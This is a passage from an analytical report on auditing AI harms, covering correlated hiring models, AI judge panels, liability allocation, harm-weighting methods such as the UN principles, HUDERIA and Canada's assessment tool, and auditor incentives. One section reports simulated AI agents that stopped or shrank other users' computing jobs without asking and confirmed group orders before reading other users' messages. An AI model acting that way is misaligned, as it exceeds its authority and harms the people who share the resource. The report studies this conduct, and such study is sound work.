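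Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently (0.75²⁰). Some of these rejections were probably correct, because the applicants were a poor fit for the job.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated why different models make the same choices. They gave ten open models a job advertisement and two applicants, and asked which applicant to interview. They varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. The exclusion rate was 5.6% after the models' initial training on large amounts of text, and 17.3% after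 post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions.

Most of the increase came from closer agreement about things other than race, sex and age, probably applicants' skills and work history. Each comparison also had to reject one of two applicants, so many of those excluded may have been the weaker candidate. The effect of age is harder to justify, because the same profiles did worse when the graduation date made the applicant look older. The models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. A single model might still pass an audit. If it chose older applicants 47% of the time and younger ones 53%, its impact ratio would be 0.89, above the four-fifths threshold.

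Auditors who use AI to check AI face the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models that labelled 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For a panel of this kind, the number of independent judges it is worth is:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of shared errors would have been less than one. An auditor who takes nine matching answers as strong confirmation could be badly misled.

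The number of suppliers is a poor measure of how independent their models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes a test that needs only the models' answers to ordinary prompts. A compression program compresses two answers separately and then together, and the more space it saves by combining them, the more structure they share. After adjustment for length and the mix of characters, this measure modestly predicted which of 38 models would choose the same wrong answers on unrelated tests, and the relationship held on all ten groups of tests. An auditor could use the method to choose which pairs of models to examine more closely.

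### Real applicants at 156 employers

The best evidence from actual hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. On average, pymetrics recommended against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant rejection.

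Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the decisions had been independent, with each applicant having the average 41.8% chance of not being recommended, the figure would have been about 3% (0.418⁴). Of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is only about 20 people. The company reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against them at several employers. At least 42 models were also used for more than one employer, and an applicant scored twice by the same model got the same score.

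The researchers compared this with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere in that experiment was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues think the extra agreement in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive effect of having one supplier. The contrast supports this, but Kline's team designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, which gave employers less reason to reject the same ones. The pymetrics data also don't show who would have been good at the job, so we can't tell from them how many rejections were wrong.

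### Does a shared model leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that sharing a hiring model leaves more people without jobs. If ten employers have 50 vacancies between them, 50 people get jobs whichever models the employers use, because an employer whose favourite candidate goes elsewhere hires the next one on its list. A shared model changes who those 50 people are. Hedden and Raghavan add that one model may be easier to check for discrimination than ten.

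Kim and colleagues' simulations partly support this view. When all employers used one model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the top candidates could choose from several offers. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage. Someone who applied for 30 jobs was about twice as likely to find work as someone who applied for one, compared with seven times as likely when employers chose at random.

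The argument is convincing where the number of places is fixed, but weaker where it is not. If ten banks use one fraud model and all freeze the same honest customer's accounts, nobody else gains an account. Even in hiring, it matters whether the people left over are the least suitable or just those one model misjudges. An auditor of the whole market should therefore count rejections and also find out who remained out of work, and for how long.

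### When everyone has their own agent

Systems can also cause harm together by interfering with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, in four simulated settings where users had to share something scarce. It compared a single agent that served everyone with a team of agents that each served one user and could message each other. The table shows results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, one of five models tested.

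| What the users shared | What counted as success | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines for testing software before a deadline | Value of the changes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time, and the patient who made way rebooked | 84% | 71% |
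| A group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About twice as often as with separate agents | |

The clinic's routine patients are the clearest third parties here, because they lose appointments to other people's agents and may have no agent of their own.

The agents failed for different reasons. In the computing setting, many never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. In the group bookings, agents often confirmed an order before reading a message about what another user wanted. An auditor who tested one of these agents with a single user would have seen none of these failures, because the test would not have involved other users' jobs or messages about what they wanted.

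Separate agents need not do worse than a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from relatives and book before ending a call, success rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. For group bookings, the researchers reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when they reran them without the rule. The booking platform would have to add that rule, so an audit that covers only the agents' developers could miss the most useful remedy.

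These were simulations, and the researchers deliberately created conflicts between users. A single agent serving everyone would also have access to everyone's requests, which competing companies or private individuals might not accept. The results show that testing agents one by one is not enough, but they do not measure how often agents cause such problems in real use.

### Who is responsible when no one firm made the difference?

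Suppose three firms, A, B and C, use the same hiring model, and 90 units of harm occur whenever at least two of them use it. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" a defendant's conduct. If A had not used the model, B and C would still have caused all 90 units. The same reasoning applies to B and to C, so the test attributes none of the harm to any of the three firms.

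The simplest alternative is to divide the harm equally. Another is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. It works as follows:

1. List every order in which the firms could have adopted the model. For three firms there are six.
2. In each order, assign the harm to the firm whose adoption triggers it. Here that is always the second firm.
3. Average the results. Each firm comes second in two of the six orders, so its share is 90 × 2/6 = 30.

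A third method divides the harm by market share. Suppose A screens 60% of applicants, B 30% and C 10%.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal division | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Market share | 54 | 27 | 9 | 90 |

Equal division and the Shapley value give the same answer here only because the firms play identical roles. If the harm required A and at least one other firm, A would trigger it in four of the six orders in which the firms could be added. A's Shapley share would then be 60, and B and C would each have 15. The Shapley value is fairer than equal division, but someone has to estimate the harm for every combination of firms, and the number of combinations rises from eight with three firms to 1,024 with ten.

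Market share is much easier to calculate, and it makes sense if harm grows with the number of people each firm screens. California's Supreme Court accepted it in 1980 for DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women, because the injured daughters couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken. But one unknown company had probably caused each injury, whereas the three employers cause harm jointly. Under market share, a fourth employer with a different, harmless model would also owe a share based on its size, even though its Shapley value would be zero.

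If all three firms bought the model from one supplier, the but-for test works again, because the harm would not occur without that supplier's product. An audit of the supplier that covered all its clients could then catch the problem. This solution fails when models from separate suppliers make the same mistakes. The harm is then a structural risk, which arises from how AI changes a market and not from one company's identifiable act. Some proposed audits leave out such risks.

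A tax avoids some of these difficulties. Faivre and Cen point out that a government can tax a measurable activity, such as electricity use, though it must still decide whether the developer, the deployer or the data centre's owner should pay. They think harms to people's rights, including discrimination, may be poorly suited to taxation. A tax therefore works better for the combined power demand of many data centres than for discrimination in hiring.

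### What an auditor of the whole market would need

To count the people whom every employer rejects, an auditor has to link records that companies normally keep apart.

| Information | What it would show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| One code per applicant, the same at every employer | Who was rejected everywhere | Suppliers, but only for their own clients |
| Each decision, with its date and position | Actual rejections, and the number to expect if decisions were independent | Employers and suppliers |
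| The model and version used | Whether a shared model explains the agreement | Suppliers |
| Performance at work | Which rejections were mistakes | Employers, but only for people they hired |
| Age, sex and race | Which groups are excluded most | Some employers and suppliers, with many gaps |
| Later employment | Whether rejected people found work elsewhere | Tax and social security authorities |

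The auditor also has to analyse each position separately, because an overall ratio can hide disparities. Bommasani and colleagues found that the ratio of Black to white applicants' selection rates was significantly below four-fifths in 10.6% of pymetrics positions, although it was 0.90 across all applications. Their data lacked race for about 60% of applicants.

A regulator is probably best placed to collect such records, because it can require them from every supplier. America's Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already gathers workforce figures from companies with at least 100 employees, but those are anonymous totals that nobody can link across employers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain suppliers' databases. Bone and colleagues want central regulators to run standardised audits that measure how closely different companies' biases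 match.

Researchers currently depend on suppliers' willingness to share data. The agreement with pymetrics let the company remove confidential information from the study but not veto its findings. It also let either side withdraw on 30 days' notice and required the university to delete the data at the end. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other suppliers from sharing data, and recommend that legislators consider requiring access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large platforms.

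Competition law is mainly a problem if employers learn too much about each other. Ten competitors that exchanged applicants' scores or agreed whom to reject would face a serious legal risk. The risk is much lower if each employer sends its records separately to a regulator or an independent auditor, who publishes only totals. Hiding the records from other employers also protects applicants, since an employer who could see that nine others had rejected someone might reject that person too.

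Privacy law restricts how an auditor can link records but doesn't forbid it. European data protection law still applies when names are replaced with codes, at least for anyone who can match the codes to people. The auditor needs a legal basis for using the records, and a further one for sensitive details such as race. A law that gave a regulator this task could provide both, limit access to the records and set a date for deleting them.

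An auditor can start by testing every widely used model on the same fictitious applicants, much as Bone and colleagues did. This requires no personal data and shows which models tend to reject the same people. To estimate how many real applicants are affected, the auditor would still have to learn which employers use each model and how closely their recruiters follow its scores.

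## Weighing different harms against each other

Suppose an auditor finds that a company's systems have wrongly rejected 200 job applicants, emitted 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and filled a quiet street with traffic. These harms have no common unit, but the company still has to decide which to fix first, and a regulator may have the staff to pursue only one. Some methods rank harms by how badly they hurt people, some add up points, and others convert everything into money. These methods can rank the same harms in opposite orders.

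### Scale, scope and irremediability

The best-known criteria come from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under the official commentary, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, the severity of a harm depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is for each person, and scope is how many people it reaches. A harm is irremediable to the extent that nobody can make the victims at least as well off as they were before it.

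| Harm | Scale | Scope | Can anyone put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A city pays welfare late | Moderate, but serious for people without savings | 350 people | Mostly, by paying what it owes, unless someone has already lost their home |
| A user makes a fake nude image of a classmate | Serious | One person | Hardly, once others have copies |
| Voice assistants hasten the decline of a language | Slight for each speaker, serious for the group | 50,000 people | Only while enough people still speak it |

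A harm can be severe on one of these elements alone, according to *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, a United Nations guide to the principles. The fake image therefore counts as severe even though it has only one victim.

Likelihood matters only for harms that haven't happened yet. Company risk managers usually give it the same weight as severity, but the guide makes severity the main factor. A 1% chance that a face recognition error puts someone in jail would take priority over a 90% chance that a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours. Likelihood then helps to rank harms of similar severity.

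The principles expect companies to address all the harm they cause to human rights. If a company can't do everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that would become impossible to remedy if it waited. Severity is relative to the other harms the company has identified, so the ranking depends on how completely it has identified them. For example, a company that never looked at its labelling contractor will omit the contractor's underpaid workers, even if it ranks everything else correctly.

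### The Council of Europe's method

The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) applies the same elements to AI. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and HUDERIA is its voluntary guidance on assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors judge the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each possible harm for each affected group.

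Scope is broader in HUDERIA than in the UN principles because it includes how long the harm lasts and how vulnerable the victims are. Assessors also consider what share of a group is affected. If a benefits model harms 500 people, that is half of a town of 1,000 but only 0.05% of a city of a million. Under HUDERIA, assessors also consider whether a system adds to harm from other systems with similar functions, which someone assessing a single hiring model could easily overlook.

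An earlier Council of Europe draft included a mechanism for combining scale, scope and likelihood into a level of risk. The adopted version makes this optional. Assessors may use a formula, a matrix or written rules, and the guidance suggests that their method should capture both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. For democracy and the rule of law, the guidance emphasises wide and lasting effects. For example, a fake video may damage an election even if it barely influences any one voter.

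This flexibility suits an organisation whose members have different laws, but it also means two teams could follow HUDERIA faithfully and rate the same system differently. An auditor could check whether a team had considered every element, but would need another criterion to judge whether the team's rating was right.

### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government prescribes the arithmetic for weighing different harms. Departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire about systems that make or support administrative decisions. The current version, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of the questions, some of which are shortened here.

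| Area | Example of a question | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Does the service reach groups that have been denied equal treatment? | 22 |
| System | Could running the system affect an ecosystem? | 17 |
| Algorithm | Is the process difficult to explain? | 15 |
| Decision | Does it concern health, benefits, immigration or jobs? | 8 |
| Impact | How could the decision affect people's rights, health or income? | 52 |
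| Data | Does the system use personal information? | 55 |
| Total | | 169 |

In the impact area, officials rate the impact on each of five things as "little to no", "moderate", "high" or "very high": rights and freedoms; equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; health and well-being; economic interests; and the sustainability of an ecosystem. They also say how reversible the effects are and how long they could last.

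The Secretariat says the tool covers the rights, health and economic interests of communities as well as individuals. But the 2025 questions on these subjects mention only individuals. Other questions cover groups among the people a department serves, but not neighbours or others who never apply for the service.

The score takes four steps:

1. Add the points for risk to get the raw impact score, out of 169.
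2. Add the points for safeguards to get the mitigation score, out of 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, which means 62 points or more, deduct 15% from the raw score.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169 and read off the level.

| Level | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate impact | 26–50% |
| III | High impact | 51–75% |
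| IV | Very high impact | 76–100% |

The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, such as the type of outside review and how closely humans must be involved in decisions.

Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) reports a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69 for a model that approves the eligibility of foreign students with routine applications and sends the rest to an officer. The mitigation score is about 90% of 77, so the department gets the 15% deduction, which lowers the raw score to 49.3. That is 29% of 169, or Level II. Without the deduction, the score would have been 34%, also Level II.

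The deduction matters more near a boundary between levels. A system with a raw score of 95 would score 56% and fall in Level III, but good safeguards would lower it to 48% and Level II. None of the safeguard categories concerns the environment, so a department could earn the deduction without addressing emissions or water use.

### What the points reward

The questions about data handling can add more points than all the questions about impact combined. A system with the worst possible answers in the impact area and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, which is only Level II. In practice such a system would also score points in other areas, but a very grave effect on people is not enough by itself to put a system in Level III.

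Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an older version of the assessment, covers a model that sorted a backlog of old unemployment claims and closed those where a recalculation would probably make no difference. Its raw score was 27 points. Questions about data contributed 14, including four because the data came from several sources. The questions about rights, health, economic interests, ecosystems, reversibility and duration contributed one point each.

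The department justified its rating of "little to no" economic impact partly by saying that few claims were likely to change. It estimated that if the model wrongly closed a claim that deserved more money, the median loss would be $300 and the average $900. In effect, the department rated the harm lower because it was unlikely, although $900 may matter a great deal to someone who has been unemployed.

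Departments that don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. A department that has never studied its system's effect on an ecosystem therefore gets the same score as one that has studied it and found no effect. Giving unknown answers a middle score would at least stop rewarding departments for not studying the effect.

Officials also rate the effects of their own systems. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares an immigration department's assessment of a tool that sorts visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The department rated the tool's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because it can approve eligibility but not refuse anyone. Applicants described long waits and refusals they couldn't understand. One, who was expecting a baby and needed their parents' help, feared that a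 second refusal would hurt the family's future chances.

These posts describe harms of waiting that an official could easily underrate, but they don't show that the tool caused any of the delays or refusals. The tool may even have shortened the wait, and people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample. Das and colleagues also found that only nine of the 65 risk questions in the published assessment called for a long written answer, so readers often can't tell why officials chose a rating.

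### Why multiplying ranks can mislead

Many companies rank each risk by severity and likelihood, then multiply the two ranks. For example, a hypothetical company might use ranks from 1 to 4 for both and measure severity by the number of days' income a person would lose.

| Rank | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1 day | Below 1% |
| 2 | 1–5 days | 1–10% |
| 3 | 6–30 days | 11–50% |
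| 4 | More than 30 days | Above 50% |

A false fraud report has a 5% chance of costing someone 300 days' income, while an account freeze has a 30% chance of costing them 10 days' income.

| Risk | Ranks multiplied | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| False fraud report | Severe (4) × unlikely (2) = 8 | 300 days × 5% = 15 days |
| Account freeze | Moderate (3) × possible (3) = 9 | 10 days × 30% = 3 days |

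The freeze gets the higher score, although its expected loss is a fifth of the false report's. The ranks show which harm is worse but not by how much. Multiplying them treats a rank of 4 as a third worse than a rank of 3, but in this case the loss is 30 times as large. If the company had numbered its top severity category 5 instead of 4, the false report would have scored 10 and come first on the same facts.

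Risks with the same score can also have very different expected losses. A 2% chance of losing 31 days' income is an expected loss of 0.6 days' income, and a 9% chance of losing 300 days' income is an expected loss of 27 days' income, but both score 8. Adding ranks instead of multiplying them, as Canada does with its points, still assumes that every point represents the same amount of harm.

When an auditor can estimate the probability and size of a harm, it is better to use those estimates directly. When they can't, they can report separate ranks for severity and probability, since "severe, unlikely" gives a reader more information than a combined score of "8".

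### Converting harm into money or healthy years

Economists can compare unlike harms by converting them to money. They count each kind of harm, multiply the count by a value per case and add up the results. Lost wages and damaged cars have market prices, but a risk of death doesn't, so economists use surveys to ask what people would pay to reduce it, or look at how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If 100,000 people would each pay €50 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death, they would together pay €5 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value of a statistical life, but it doesn't mean that anyone would agree to die for €5 million. The estimate of $49 million for 4.4 deaths a year from the turbines near Memphis works out at about $11 million per death.

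Harm to health can instead be measured in healthy life years. A year in full health counts as one, and a year with an illness counts as less. Suppose a faulty medical model causes one death 20 years early and gives 100 people six months of depression, which lowers the value of that time by 40%. The death and the depression each take away 20 healthy years (for the depression, 100 × 0.5 × 0.4). This method avoids putting a price on life, but it doesn't measure loss of privacy or the loss of a language. It can also disadvantage disabled people. If a year with a person's condition counts as 0.6, saving ten years of their life counts as only six healthy years.

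For greenhouse gases, economists use the social cost of carbon, the total future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They model how much the tonne adds to warming and how much damage that warming does each year to crops, health and property. They then discount the later damage to a present value. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 at $190 with a discount rate of 2%, and $340 with a rate of 1.5%. Choosing the rate is partly an ethical judgement about how much weight to give people not yet born. A government that counts only damage within its own borders will get a much lower figure.

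### Objections to a common unit

Comparing harms by their money value can be used to justify violating someone's rights. Suppose an analyst values a day of wrongful detention at €500, and a human check of the evidence would cost €600 for each day of detention it prevents. Skipping the check would therefore be cheaper. People who believe in a right not to be wrongly detained would reply that the state or company should not make that trade, even if it later pays full compensation.

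Unequal incomes distort estimates of harm based on what people would pay to avoid it. A household on €100,000 a year might pay €500 to avoid the noise of a data centre, while one on €10,000 could afford only €50. If the developer chooses the site with the lowest total, it will build next to the poorer household, although both would sleep equally badly. Analysts can reduce the problem by using one value for everyone, as governments commonly do for deaths, or by giving more weight to losses by poorer people. Under one common assumption, €10 matters as much to someone on €10,000 a year as €100 does to someone on €100,000.

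Some people refuse to put a price on certain things. If residents say that no sum would compensate them for losing a burial ground to a data centre, the analyst can record their answer as zero, leave it out or invent a very large number. Each choice produces a different total, and none accurately represents the residents' answer.

Economists have a good reply to part of this. Budgets are limited, so a city that declines to spend €1 million on preventing one wrongful detention has implicitly set a limit on what it will spend to prevent one, and stating that value openly lets people challenge it. Leaving a harm out of the calculation often amounts to valuing it at zero. This shows that choices involve trade-offs, but not that one number can capture everything lost in a detention, or that a company may decide the number for its own victims.

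### One case, two rankings

A hypothetical payments company uses AI to detect fraud. In one year the system wrongly charges 100,000 people €10 each, and the police wrongly detain five people because of its false reports. Running the system emits 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An analyst values each detention at €50,000 and each tonne at €200.

| Harm | Calculation | Value | Rank by money | Rank by severity |
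|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful charges | 100,000 × €10 | €1,000,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Carbon dioxide | 2,000 × €200 | €400,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrongful detention | 5 × €50,000 | €250,000 | 3 | 1 |

The severity ranking orders harms first by how grave they are for each person, then by whether they can be reversed. The number of people affected only decides the order of harms that are otherwise similar. Detention comes first because it is by far the gravest harm and nobody can give back the time. Emissions come second, ahead of the €10 loss, because their effects last for centuries, while the company can refund the money. Ranking emissions second is debatable, since 2,000 tonnes does very little harm to any one person.

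The ranking by money depends heavily on the monetary value assigned to each harm. Detention would rank second if each case were valued at more than €80,000, and first above €200,000. Emissions would overtake the wrongful charges at more than €500 a tonne and fall to last place below €125. An auditor who uses money should report these thresholds, so that readers who would assign different values can see whether the ranking would change.

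Adding harms into a single total obscures even more than ranking them. The three harms add up to €1.65 million. If wrongful charges fell by 30% the next year while detentions doubled to ten, the total would drop to €1.6 million and the company could announce an improvement.

Ranking strictly by severity also produces absurd results. If the 100,000 people each lost €1,000 instead of €10, some would miss their rent, but a rule that always puts detention first would still rank one person's hour in a police station above all their losses. A sensible compromise is for the company to set a threshold of severity, deal first with any harm above it, whatever the total value, and compare the rest in terms of money. Here that would mean correcting the false reports immediately and then comparing the refunds with a cut in emissions.

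The order also doesn't determine how much to spend on each harm. A human check before each police report might cost €20,000 a year, while refunding the charges costs €1 million. The company could put detention first and still spend most of its money on refunds.

### A matrix without a total

Cathy O'Neil and colleagues at the auditing firm ORCAA set out harms in an ethical matrix instead of adding them into a total. The matrix, described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, has a row for each group with a stake in the system and a column for each concern. The auditors ask representatives of each group how the system could fail or benefit them. They then colour each cell by how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. Red means someone could suffer grave harm or the system breaks a hard constraint, such as a law. Yellow means there is some ethical worry, and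 green means there is none.

For the payments company, a simple matrix might look like this.

| Stakeholder | Wrongful charges | False police reports | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most customers | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Customers with no savings | Red, if a charge makes a rent payment fail | Yellow | Green |
| People the police detain | Green | Red | Green |
| The company | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
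| People exposed to floods and heat | Green | Green | Yellow |

The second row shows why O'Neil and colleagues separate subgroups with different concerns. An average loss of €10 can be serious for a customer whose account is nearly empty, even though it looks trivial overall. Because there is no total, green cells elsewhere can't cancel out a red one.

They also sketch a matrix for Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered as a replacement for its telephone helpline. The association took it down in May 2023 after it gave users harmful diet advice. The matrix has one row for visitors in general and another for visitors with an eating disorder, for whom the same advice could trigger a relapse. Psychologists also have a row because they care about what happens to their patients, even though they might never use the chatbot themselves.

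The matrix doesn't show which red cell to fix first, and different auditors might colour the same cell differently. O'Neil and colleagues leave the balance between groups to discussion, and people keep revising the matrix as new concerns emerge. This works well while a company is designing a system, but a regulator comparing several companies would probably also need fixed rules for what counts as red.

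### Who should set the weights

Companies often set the weights themselves. The OECD's guidance on responsible AI gives the example of enterprises setting thresholds for low, medium and high severity and likelihood. HUDERIA leaves the choice of method to the authorities or the team responsible for the system. Companies know their systems well, but a company that expects to cause many small losses and a few detentions has an interest in choosing a scale that gives the detentions little weight.

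Canada partly separates the two tasks. The Treasury Board Secretariat decides how many points each answer is worth, and the department chooses the answers. This stops a department from changing the formula to suit its system, but the visa assessment shows how much the score still depends on whoever decides that an effect is "little to no" rather than "moderate".

People who suffer a harm usually know best how bad it is. HUDERIA recommends considering the views of people who are especially at risk or vulnerable, or least able to influence the system. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) describe an assessment of a computer vision pilot in San José as part of an effort to show how affected communities can have more say. They also ask who pays for such work and how organisations respond to the evidence.

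Affected groups can't set the weights alone, because they disagree. Residents beside a data centre may care most about noise, while people in a flood zone may care most about carbon emissions. Each group also has a reason to rate its own harm highly, and the company has a reason to rate it low. An auditor is a poor judge between them, because knowing how to measure harm doesn't give an auditor the authority to decide how much a detention matters compared with a tonne of carbon.

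The fairest arrangement is probably for a public body to set the weights after hearing from the affected groups, and to publish them before anyone measures a particular system. The auditor would then supply the facts and show how the result would change under other reasonable weights. Where no public body has set weights, an auditor can ask the client to commit to its own in advance, and report each harm separately for readers who reject those weights.

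### Can benefits to users offset harm to others?

A patient may reasonably accept a drug's side effects in return for a cure, because the same person gets both. An exchange is harder to justify when one person gets the benefit and another the harm. If the navigation app in the earlier example had 2,000 users instead of 1,000, they would save more time in total than the 400 other people lose, but each of those 400 would still lose ten minutes.

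Many economists would call this an improvement if the users could compensate the others and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. The argument is more persuasive when somebody does pay, for example if the app's developer funds traffic calming on the affected streets. Compensation can work for small losses of time or money, but it is a poor remedy for wrongful detention, because the victims never had the chance to refuse the exchange.

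Under the UN principles, a company can't make up for failing to respect human rights in one part of its business by doing good in another. HUDERIA is more permissive and lets assessors consider whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks. They also consider whether its effects are fair across groups and whether its use is incompatible with human rights. In Canada, officials describe the benefits they expect from a system, but only safeguards reduce its score, so those benefits don't lower its impact level.

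A complete ban on offsetting would go too far. Ambulances endanger pedestrians, and we accept the risk because any of those pedestrians might need an ambulance one day. Many third parties harmed by AI have no similar prospect of benefiting from it. A woman depicted in a fake nude image gains nothing from the image generator's popularity, and a family living beside a gas turbine that powers a chatbot breathes the exhaust whether or not they use the chatbot. Offsetting is easiest to defend when the harm is slight, there is no less harmful way to get the benefit, and the people harmed either share in the benefit or receive compensation.

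An auditor can show the trade-off between groups by reporting the benefits and harms for each one. If the payments company's system prevents €5 million of fraud against its customers, subtracting the €1.65 million of harm leaves a net benefit of €3.35 million. That figure alone would not show that the police had detained five people, or whether any of them was a customer.

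## Whom the auditor works for

An auditor can report harm to third parties only if the terms of the audit allow the auditor to look for it. In most commercial audits, the audited company chooses the auditor, pays the fee, writes the instructions and supplies the evidence. Each of these gives the company a chance to keep such harm out of the findings, often without asking anyone to be dishonest.

### What the client controls

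Suppose the retail chain hires an auditor to examine its hiring tool. The chain limits the audit to sex discrimination since January, supplies a summary of selection rates instead of the logs, and keeps control over what is published. A careful auditor could then write an accurate report that leaves out older applicants, data labellers and everyone the tool wrongly rejected.

Payment also gives the auditor a reason to be lenient about whatever remains in scope. In an invented example, the auditor makes a profit of €10,000 a year from the chain and hopes to keep the work for five more years. A critical report has a 60% chance of ending the relationship, an expected loss of €30,000. Hiding a failure has a 5% chance of costing the auditor a licence worth €400,000, an expected loss of €20,000, so hiding it is €10,000 cheaper. Few auditors would calculate this explicitly, but the incentive may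 still affect how closely they check a doubtful figure.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and finds that AI policy proposals focus on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. These audits mostly address the concerns of regulators and customers, because the companies want to reduce their legal risk.

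Whoever controls publication can distort even a sound audit. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised that its software was "100% accurate" across all demographic groups under a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation. Raji and colleagues point out that the claim did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had obtained its photos of people's faces.

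The people harmed have no comparable influence. A rejected applicant can't add a question to the auditor's instructions or challenge the chain's account of what happened, and may not know that an audit is taking place. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in a draft. That is fair to the company, but if nobody else comments, the company will be the only source of corrections.

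An auditor without a client can still set too narrow a scope. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government body, regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It therefore missed that the software could be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

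The best evidence on how much an auditor's incentives matter comes from factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a new way of hiring pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollutants, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

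The rules already included some safeguards. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But the plant still chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a full set of samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking the samples at all.

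The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common pool.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

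Late in the second year, the researchers also rechecked a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with what the plants were actually releasing.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
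| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, while the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the reformed system.

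Pollution also fell at plants under the reformed system, where average readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to rule out chance. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants under the usual system, and it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

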